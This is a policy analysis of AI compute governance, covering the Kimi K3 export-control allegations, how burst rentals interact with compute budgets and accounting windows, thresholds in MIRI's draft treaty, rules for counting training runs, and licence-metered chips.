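In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within days, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking US export controls. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan 2026, *White House*).

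If Moonshot rented those chips for a single run, the deal was a burst rental, in which a developer rents a very large cluster for days or weeks. Burst rentals are a hard case for a computation budget because a company can use up a year's allowance in a few weeks. How much the budget still limits the company depends mainly on the accounting period.

### What is known about Kimi K3

Kratsios did not say that Moonshot rented the chips in Thailand, or that it used them for Kimi K3. But the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk has since told Hindustan Times that the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on GB300 servers in Thailand. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) points out that Kratsios published no evidence for his accusation.

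The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Hamit's (2026) *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* reports that Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the company later denied a separate accusation, that it had improved K3 by training it on the outputs of an American model, but this denial does not address the chips.

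Press reports also disagree about where Moonshot trained the model. The Next Web relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot used about 20,000 Nvidia chips that its investor Alibaba supplied, in an unknown location. Bloomberg's sources said they were H200s, an older type than the GB300. Alibaba called that "completely groundless" but did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company also had access to newer chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them.

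Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises a third account, from The Information, in which no single supplier had enough of the newer chips, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies and improved the network between their data centres. These accounts could all be partly true, since a developer can use different clusters for different stages of training.

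None of them gives the length of the run or the number of chips in Thailand. The company's launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), also omits the cluster size and training time. The model's published specifications allow only a rough calculation. K3 uses a small part of its network for each token, about which the model page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives a figure of 104 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter, training takes about 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

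If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% efficiency, 20,000 H200s, which have the same peak rate as H100s, would have needed 27 days. Twice as many tokens would have taken 55 days. The 27-day run would have used 13 million H100-hours. On these assumptions, a state with a budget equal to what 50,000 H100s provide in a year could have trained K3 with 3% of it.

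### What developers can rent for a short time

Cloud companies sell short reservations, but mostly for modest numbers of chips. Amazon's cloud division, for example, has offered blocks of up to 512 chips (64 servers with eight chips each) for up to six months.

Moonshot's only reported rental with a published price was even smaller. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes financing documents seen by Bloomberg for 32 servers in Qingyang, China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 B300s, equivalent to about 580 H100s at 16-bit precision. According to the documents, the deal was worth $64.8 million, which Bloomberg estimated was about 350% above the US rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. The deal dates from August, after K3's release, so these servers can't have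 trained it.

Companies usually get larger clusters by negotiating long leases. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns. A tenant with a long lease that normally uses its chips to serve customers could still switch most of them to one training run for a few weeks, and an inspector who looked only for short contracts would miss this.

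A short rental of 500,000 H100s would be exceptional. It would take up more than 40% of the 1.2 million H100s that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent in large clusters. ChinaTalk says that total is roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, five weeks would cost $840 million. A rich government could afford that, but it would also need a host whose other customers could do without the chips.

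### A year's budget in 36.5 days

Suppose a state has an annual budget equal to 50,000 H100s running all year, or 438 million H100-hours, and its companies rent all their chips abroad. With no idle hours and 40% efficiency, the budget allows 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The companies could rent 50,000 H100s for the whole year, or one of them could rent 500,000 for 36.5 days. Both options would use the same number of chip-hours and so do the same amount of computation.

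An annual budget therefore limits how large a run can get within the year, but not how fast it finishes. A cap of 50,000 chips that included rentals would stop the burst on its first day, although a developer could still do 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year. If the cap covered only chips inside the state's borders, it would not limit the rental, and the company could keep 500,000 rented chips for the full year and do ten times as much computation.

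In practice, the burst would probably yield less computation than the slower run, because a job on more chips loses more time to communication. If efficiency fell from 40% to 30%, the same budget would provide 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The burst would also leave the state with no allowance for the other 328.5 days, so its hospitals, banks and software companies would have to stop using AI chips. If the government reserved half the budget for them, the burst could last only 18 days. Losing the use of AI chips for the rest of the year would deter most governments from using the whole budget on one run, but not one that expected the resulting model to be worth a year of disruption.

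### Shorter periods and the New Year problem

Dividing the budget into quarters reduces the largest burst possible within one period. Each quarter's allowance is 109.5 million H100-hours. A cluster of 500,000 chips would use that up in nine days, after doing 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With monthly budgets, the same cluster would use up its allowance in three days, after doing 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

But the developer can save the partly trained model and continue when the next period begins. Four quarterly budgets add up to the same 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as one annual budget, so splitting the budget makes the developer wait between bursts but doesn't limit the final size of the training run.

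Calendar periods also allow a developer to combine two budgets. If a developer with 500,000 chips and a full annual budget starts on 25 November, it uses up that budget at midnight on 31 December, then gets a new one and can continue until 6 February. In 73 days it does 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what the parties meant to allow in a year, without breaking the rule. Quarterly budgets have the same flaw on a smaller scale: a developer could do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days around the end of a quarter.

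For ordinary users, calendar years are the easiest system to understand. A company knows its allowance on 1 January and can plan around it. However, unused hours expire at the end of the year, so some companies would run low-value jobs in December rather than lose them. Shorter periods make this happen more often and also cause trouble for any business with uneven demand, such as a retailer that needs most of its computation before Christmas.

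### Rolling windows

A rolling window prevents the New Year problem by applying the limit to every period of 365 consecutive days. Each day, inspectors add the latest day's use to the total and drop the oldest day's. A company that finished a 36.5-day burst on 31 December would still have no allowance on 1 January. It could not start again until the first day of the burst dropped out of the window, and it would then regain 12 million H100-hours a day, the amount it had used on each day of the burst.

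The window makes planning harder. How much a company can use this March depends on how much it used last March, so one busy month reduces what it can use for a year and then gives it a sudden surplus. The window also complicates trading, because a buyer needs to know when the purchased hours will drop out of its total. Inspectors have to keep daily records for at least a year, though cloud companies already keep detailed records to bill customers.

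Shortening a rolling window slows a burst much more than shortening a calendar period does. With a limit of 36 million H100-hours in any 30 days, 500,000 chips could run for only three days and would then have to sit idle for the other 27. A one-hour window with a proportionally smaller budget would in effect limit the number of chips running at once to about 50,000.

### Carry-over and borrowing

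Carry-over lets a state use this year's unused hours next year. This reduces the December rush and suits users whose projects slip by a few weeks. But without a limit, a state could save its allowance for three years and use four budgets at once. With 500,000 chips, it would then do 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 146 days. The tuna states allowed generous carry-over at first and later banned it.

Letting a state save at most 10% of a year's budget would keep most of the convenience. The state could then use at most 482 million H100-hours in one year, enough for 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Saved hours would also have to expire after a year, since otherwise a state could add another 10% every year.

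Borrowing lets a state use part of next year's budget early, which helps when demand rises unexpectedly, as it did for Kimi K3. According to Asianet Newsable, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of the launch because it didn't have enough chips. Borrowing 10% of its annual budget would give a state 43.8 million extra H100-hours, equal to 60,000 H100s for a month.

Borrowing is riskier than carry-over, even when the amounts are equal. A state that borrows hours has its trained model before it repays anything and can then leave the agreement, whereas a state that carries hours over has already used less than its budget. The parties could reduce this risk by allowing borrowed hours only for serving customers, but inspectors would then need to verify what the chips were being used for.

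### Rate ceilings

A rate ceiling limits how much chip capacity one user may run at once, whether it owns or rents the chips. With a ceiling of 100,000 H100s, a company would need half a year instead of 36.5 days to use up the state's annual budget. The ceiling would not limit total computation, so the company would still need a budget.

The parties would have to add up a user's chips across all its suppliers. If The Information's account of Kimi K3 is right, a separate limit for each data centre or cloud company would have missed part of the cluster. Companies under common ownership should also share one ceiling. Otherwise, a developer could set up five subsidiaries with 100,000 chips each and connect their clusters for one run.

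A ceiling would barely affect research groups and small companies, because they never come near 100,000 chips. It would restrict the largest online services more, since they may need that many at peak times just to answer requests. To avoid this, the ceiling could apply only to chips working together on one job. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run a copy of K3, so a service with 200,000 chips could divide them into more than 3,000 groups of that size, each far below the ceiling. But the same chips could be connected for training, so inspectors would have to monitor traffic between the groups.

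The table compares these rules for a company that can rent 500,000 H100s and has the state's whole budget to itself. Every rule allows an average of 438 million H100-hours a year. The second column shows the most computation the company can do at full speed without pausing.

| Rule | Most computation at full speed | Time taken | Shortest time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 73 days | 5.9 days |
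| Calendar year with 10% carry-over or borrowing | 1.31 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 77 days | 5.9 days |
| Calendar quarter | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 days | 5.9 days |
| Any 365 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 36.5 days | 5.9 days |
| Any 30 days | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 33 days |
| Calendar year with a ceiling of 100,000 H100s | 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 365 days | 29 days |

Most of the rules don't affect how quickly the company reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, because that total fits within the budget for one or two periods. Only the 30-day window and the rate ceiling slow it down.

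### How long training runs last

If the window were at least as long as the longest training run, the budget would limit the size of any run. A run longer than the window could exceed the budget, because part of its computation would drop out of the count before it finished.

Developers have a reason not to train for too long. In *The Longest Training Run* (2022), Epoch AI argued that a run lasting more than about 14 or 15 months would lose to one that started later with better chips and algorithms. The reasoning can be put simply. Suppose two developers want to finish on the same date, and each must fix its chips and methods when it starts. If the amount of progress a developer can buy per day of training grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

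L × e^(−gL)

Starting earlier gives the developer more days but leaves it with older technology, which lowers its progress per day. The product of days and progress per day is highest when the run's length L is 1/g. If progress per day doubles every year, g is about 0.69 and the best length is 17 months. If it triples, g is about 1.1 and the best length is 11 months.

A computation budget lowers g. Growth in spending normally contributes to g because a developer that waits can afford a larger cluster, but under a fixed budget, waiting doesn't let it use more H100-hours. Faster chips don't help either, because they use up the allowance faster. Better algorithms are then the main reason to wait. A lower g makes longer runs worthwhile, so the parties should not assume that runs under a budget would be as short as today's.

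Actual runs have generally been much shorter than this limit. In Epoch AI's later data, the training time of notable models has grown by about 20% a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer whose runs take 100 days now would be doing year-long runs in about seven years.

A 365-day window is therefore long enough for most runs, but not for the longest that Epoch AI considered worthwhile. A company that kept 50,000 H100s busy for 15 months would do 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter more than the annual budget. A two-year window would cover the whole run, but it would also let the company use two years' allowance in 73 days. Because a longer window always allows larger bursts, a single window can't limit both the total size of a run and its speed.

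Two windows together would work better. The parties could allow 438 million H100-hours in any 365 days and no more than 54 million in any 30, which is 1.5 times the 30-day average. A company with 500,000 chips would then need at least 31 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and about 240 days to use the whole annual budget. Users could still have busy months as long as the state's total stayed within the 30-day limit. After a year or two, the parties could adjust that limit using records of how much national demand varies.

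Lin cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. This is only one unnamed source's forecast, but it suggests that a developer short of chips would wait longer between models rather than give up training them.

### Charging a run that spans two periods

With a rolling window, inspectors charge chip-hours on the day the company holds them. Calendar budgets also require a choice about how to charge a rental that spans two years. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s from 1 December to 28 February, for a total of 43.2 million H100-hours. Charging by the day puts 14.9 million in the old year and 28.3 million in the new one. This method matches the rental records but does not solve the New Year problem.

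The parties could instead count the whole run against the budget for the year in which it started. A company could then never use more than one annual budget on a single run, so a 73-day burst across New Year would break the rule. But the company could stop on 31 December and call the rest of the training a new run. To prevent this, the parties would have to treat any training that continued from a saved model as part of the original run. Inspectors would then have to trace each model's history as well as count chips, and a company that improved one model for several years would have to count all of that training against the first year's budget.

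Charging a company's allowance at the end of a run would be the worst choice. The company could do all the computation before anyone checked whether the allowance covered it, and it could postpone the charge by keeping the run technically open.

The simplest workable rule is to deduct hours from the allowance each day, but check before the rental starts that the allowance can cover it. The company would set aside enough hours from each period for its reservation, and the cloud provider would refuse the booking if the state didn't have them. The parties should also fix a single time zone, since with 500,000 chips, moving midnight by one hour would shift half a million H100-hours to a different day.

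### The shortest time to a forbidden total

Suppose the parties forbid any training run above a certain total, because they think models of that size could be dangerous. The shortest time in which a developer could reach it is the total divided by the cluster's effective rate:

t = F / (N × P × e)

where F is the forbidden total in FLOP, and N, P and e are again the number of chips, their peak rate and their efficiency. The formula leaves out occupancy because a developer in a hurry would keep every chip on the job. The table gives the result for 10²⁶ FLOP with H100s at 40% efficiency.

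| H100s | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to use the annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 59 days | 365 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 182.5 days |
| 500,000 | 5.9 days | 36.5 days |
| 1 million | 2.9 days | 18 days |

If the total is more than one window's budget, the developer also has to wait. For a rolling window of length W with a budget of B FLOP, and a cluster with an effective rate R, the shortest time is

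t = (k − 1) × W + (F − (k − 1) × B) / R

where k is the number of budgets needed, F/B rounded up. A limit of 54 million H100-hours in any 30 days gives B = 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes two budgets. The developer waits until day 30 to continue and needs another 1.3 days to finish. Renting more chips would shorten only the last part.

The length of the run matters because other governments can't intervene until they notice it. Suppose they receive usage reports once a month and need two more weeks to agree on a response. Even if a developer with 50,000 chips started the day after a report, it would be about two weeks from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP when the governments acted. With 500,000 chips, it would have finished more than five weeks before they acted. Nuclear negotiators use a similar measure called breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb.

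A faster cluster also allows more attempts before anyone reacts. The annual budget is enough for six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, however many chips the developer uses. With 50,000 chips, six runs take almost a year, and other governments have about two months to respond to each one. With 500,000, the developer could finish all six in 35 days and use each failure to correct the next attempt. At that pace, it would also have less time to test partly trained versions for dangerous behaviour.

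Advance notice could restore some of the warning time. If cloud companies had to report any reservation above 50,000 H100s at least 30 days before it started, inspectors would have 36 days before a burst of 500,000 chips reached 10²⁶ FLOP. Ordinary users would rarely need to give notice, and the few companies that rent on this scale already plan months ahead. Inspectors would need their own copy of each contract from the day of signing, because records can change later. Stan reports that the financing records in the Qingyang case no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked about the deal.

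## A draft treaty that caps both clusters and training runs

Governments that fear a single very large training run can forbid runs above a fixed total of computation. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a draft agreement that combines such a limit with a cap on the size of unmonitored chip clusters. MIRI believes that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the draft as an example in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

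The draft treaty is meant to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and either could veto decisions of its inspection agency, the Coalition Technical Body.

The idea is older than MIRI's text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In an earlier version of MIRI's draft, *Article IV*, medium-sized training runs would have needed approval from an international agency, which was assumed if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The November text instead requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The numerical limits stayed the same, and Scher and colleagues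 kept them in a 2026 conference paper.

### The limits on clusters and training

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would have to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and place it in a site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

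Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would therefore need monitoring. The draft also restricts research on training a single model across separate sites, since better methods would weaken the cluster limit.

A cluster also needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This limit makes up for a weakness of the H100-equivalent, which counts only peak rate. By that measure alone, an owner could keep more than 100 of Nvidia's H20s unmonitored. Because each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, the memory limit requires monitoring once the owner has 14.

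Broken and surplus chips would keep counting until inspectors certified their destruction. US officials had left unclear how to treat such chips under the 2025 country caps.

For training, Scher and colleagues set three thresholds:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a state must report a run before it starts, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and wait for approval.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which means any training after a model's initial pre-training. All further training of models that existed before the agreement falls into this category.
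- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans all training.

The inspection agency could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology, and could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for these purposes.

The draft counts the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would therefore not lower a developer's count, which is also the case under the European Commission's method.

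### How the limits fit together

The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold with H100s running continuously at 16-bit precision and 40% efficiency.

| Threshold | What happens above it | H100-hours needed | Time with 16 H100s | Time with 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval | 7,020 | 18 days | 8 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on post-training | 70,200 | 6 months | 1.4 hours |
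| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 702,000 | 5 years | 14 hours |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take less time, 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency. On either calculation, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could easily reach the 10²² threshold but would struggle to reach 10²⁴. Even two years is longer than the 14 or 15 months that Epoch AI considered worthwhile for a training run.

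The cluster limit in effect caps the rate at which a developer can compute on unmonitored chips. It therefore determines how long a developer would need to break the training ban without using a monitored site, and how much time other governments would have to detect the violation. If the parties raised the training ban's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and still wanted a violation to take five years, they could raise the cluster limit to 1,600 H100s.

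Larger clusters are easier to find, which is an argument for higher limits. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably, but MIRI gave this problem little weight when it chose the limits.

A large data centre could reach the banned amount of training computation so quickly that the delay gives almost no protection, so the agreement depends on inspectors being able to tell what the chips are doing. A secret data centre would be worse. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out the existence of a facility with 10,000 H100s if its owner actively concealed it. Such a facility could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days.

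### Unlimited runs below the threshold

A per-run limit restricts the computation used to train each model, but not the total used by a company or country. Fifty thousand H100s running all year at 40% efficiency perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about 620 runs just below the banned size. A state with twice as many chips could do about 1,240. Inspectors could refuse to approve some of these runs, but the draft sets no annual limit on the number of runs.

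Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need approval. One cluster of 16 H100s could complete about 20 runs just under that size a year. A thousand such clusters in different places could complete about 20,000, for a total of about 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, without anyone having to report a run. States would have to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales and prevent owners from combining small clusters, but the draft does not limit how many separate clusters a country can have.

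Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep each underground nuclear test below 150 kilotons but did not set a fixed number of tests. Likewise, MIRI's limit could stop a state from training one very large model while leaving it free to train hundreds of smaller ones.

The draft treaty also sets no national cap on chips. A state could keep any number of chips in monitored sites and use them all year to run existing models. The provision closest to a cap would let the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit the annual production of AI chips. Its purpose is to stop a state from building up a large stock and then leaving the agreement, which it could do with 12 months' notice.

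A national budget has the opposite weakness, because a state could use all of it on one run. A budget equal to the yearly output of those 50,000 H100s would allow a run more than 600 times as large as MIRI's limit. The parties would need both a per-run limit to restrict the largest model and a budget to restrict total use.

Hundreds of permitted runs could still help developers find better training methods. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research on more efficient algorithms and would limit runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list.

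### Computation and dangerous capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training, and afterward it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. The treaty instead caps the FLOP used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. Inspectors can check that estimate against the chips the developer uses.

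The main evidence for using FLOP as a substitute comes from scaling laws, the regularities researchers find when they train models of different sizes. The more computation they use for pre-training, the better the model predicts text it has not seen. Developers use small experiments to forecast how well a large model will do this.

Predicting text is not dangerous in itself, so a regulator must also link prediction to scores on tests of ability, and those scores to what a model can do in practice, such as helping someone make a weapon or carrying out AI research. MIRI cites research that found a close correlation between training computation and test scores. The link from scores to practical ability is much weaker, because a model can do well on a test and still fail at the real task, or the testers may fail to bring out abilities that it has.

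Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and the quality of data stay the same. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. It expects training computation to be a better guide to ability under its agreement, because the research restrictions would slow this decline. The per-run limit therefore depends on the research restrictions, which may be harder to enforce. Researchers know less about how ability depends on the computation used in post-training, or used by a finished model to work on a problem for longer.

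The evidence supports the general claim that more training computation produces more capable models, but not that danger begins at 10²⁴ FLOP or any other number. MIRI accepts this and describes its ban as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the agreement.

### A ban below models already in use

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, about 30 of them with more than 10²⁵. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as the threshold for MIRI's ban.

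MIRI argues for a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would be too much. On this view, the fact that these models have not caused a catastrophe doesn't show that the parties could set the ban much higher without adding much risk. MIRI compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also chose a low number because it expected the agreement to start a year or two later. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of writing.

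This second reason justifies a margin of about a factor of nine, which explains why the ban is below DeepSeek-R1 but not why it is so far below Grok 4. The rest of the gap comes from caution. Readers will find that more persuasive if they think a catastrophe is likely and expect to lose little by stopping. MIRI acknowledges that too low a limit would give up a lot of valuable technology.

MIRI also replies that people could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. This makes the ban much less disruptive at first, but it favours whoever already has a large model. A university that wanted to train a model on the scale of Apertus would need almost seven times the computation permitted for a new model, while American and Chinese companies could keep offering customers much larger ones.

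It also leaves the risks of existing models in place. Scher and colleagues compare their low limit to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, but their draft would let the largest existing models stay in use. In late 2025 MIRI did not consider those models dangerous enough to threaten the agreement's aim, although it noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If governments waited until someone had trained a more dangerous model, they would have to control the running of that model as well as limit new training.

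### Thresholds in other proposals and in law

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which set numerical thresholds. The four are MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table lists these four alongside three existing laws.

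| Proposal or law | Approval, licence or legal duties above | Ban on training above | Ban on computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
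| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ FLOP | None | None |

If the speed limits refer to peak rates at 16 bits, they equal about 10,100 H100s in *A Narrow Path* and 101,000 in *Keep the Future Human*. At 40% efficiency, a cluster would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the first limit and about nine and a half months at the second. Only the first limit would therefore delay a forbidden run for longer than most developers would be willing to train.

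Unlike all four proposals, the laws let a developer train as large a model as it likes, provided it meets certain duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act also impose duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

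Errors in counting matter more for a ban than for a reporting rule. The European Commission's 30% margin may be good enough for deciding who has to file a report. But under MIRI's draft, a developer that estimated a run at 9 × 10²³ FLOP and was 30% too low would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the ban's threshold.

### What counts as one run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters through learning or search. This definition includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. But the articles that define and limit training contain no rule for adding up several runs on the same model.

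Post-training shows why the parties would need a rule for counting several runs as one. A developer could pre-train a new model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP and then carry out ten rounds of post-training with just under 10²³ each. Every run would be within its limit, but the model would have received almost 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds. But if the developer instead used 100 rounds of just under 10²² FLOP, which would add the same amount, inspectors could refuse them only by treating the rounds as a single run.

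The existing laws avoid this problem by adding up the training of each model. The EU counts the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original run. MIRI's draft could use the same method, counting all the training that led to a model's current parameters. For models older than the agreement, the count could start at zero on the day the agreement took effect, and all later post-training would have to fit within 10²³ FLOP.

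Reinforcement learning needs a further rule. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Suppose the model generates ten answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best one. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on a token takes six, so generating the ten answers takes 20 operations for every six used in training. An inspector who counted only the training would record less than a quarter of the computation. MIRI's phrase "any computational process" suggests that both generation and training should count.

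It is less clear whether the definition covers training data that a different model generates. If a model with the 104 billion active parameters of Kimi K3 wrote a trillion tokens to train a new model, it would use about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the ban's threshold. The EU's method would count this computation, but under MIRI's definition a developer could argue that no training had taken place, because the generating model's parameters don't change.

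Whether a limit should count failed attempts depends on its purpose. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, discovers a mistake, returns to a copy saved at 6 × 10²³ and continues until the new version reaches 9.9 × 10²³. The chips have done almost 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 9.9 × 10²³ of that went into the finished model. A limit on how capable one model can become should use the smaller figure, because the discarded training did not shape the model's parameters, while a national budget should count everything the chips did.

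Searches for the best training settings are an exception. If a developer tries 50 settings with 2 × 10²² FLOP each and keeps the best model, the 49 discarded runs still informed that choice. MIRI's draft treats a large search as training, so the whole search would count as 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging the parameters of two versions. Averaging takes almost no computation, so a rule that counted only this last step would miss nearly all the computation behind the merged model. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, makes two copies, trains each on different material with another 3 × 10²³ FLOP and merges them. Each copy has received 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold, but the correct total for the merged model is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above it. Adding the two copies' totals would give 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it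 would count the shared pre-training twice.

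## Chips licensed for a fixed amount of use

Inspectors enforcing MIRI's draft would have to work out what the chips at a monitored site were doing. Some researchers would rather build the limit into the chip. Each chip would need a valid licence to run, in the form of a digitally signed message permitting a set amount of use, and would stop once it had used that amount. A regulator could then limit a country's computation by limiting the licences it issued, however many chips the country had. No chip known to be on sale has this mechanism.

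### How a licence works

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed building export rules into chips in January 2024. That spring, the researcher James Petrie published a detailed design for one such mechanism, offline licensing, which other researchers had outlined. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, wanted to make smuggled chips useless and to do it quickly, by changing only the firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. His design has five steps:

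1. **Issue.** The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. The regulator returns a small signed file containing that number, a licence number and an allowance. The owner can do this by email, so the chip itself never has to be online.
2. **Check.** The chip confirms that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip and that it has not used the licence before. It then adds the allowance to its meter.
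3. **Count.** The chip subtracts from the allowance as it runs.
4. **Expire.** When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.
5. **Renew.** The owner applies again. To shut the chip down, the regulator only has to refuse.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the regular pulses that time a chip's operations. On a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a second, for example, the licence would last about 6.4 days.

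In the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence. An owner who switched a chip off after one day of a 6.4-day licence would waste 84% of it, so the total computation licensed would overstate the total used. The chip also needs tamper-resistant memory to record used licences, and existing chips may have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. With 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last 18 days.

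### What the meter counts

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use. A licence could instead expire on a set date or allow a fixed number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests counting memory transfers, which would be a better measure for inference on chips like the H20.

Suppose a regulator wants each licence to cover 30 days of continuous work by an H100 at 40% efficiency. It could set an end date 30 days away, or allow 4.7 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles or 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table shows how long each licence would last, assuming that the clock runs at one speed whenever the chip is on and that the chip keeps its allowance when it is off.

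| How the owner uses the chip | End date | Clock cycles | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy all the time at 40% efficiency | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Busy half the time, on but idle otherwise | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Busy half the time, off otherwise | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Busy all the time at 20% efficiency | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
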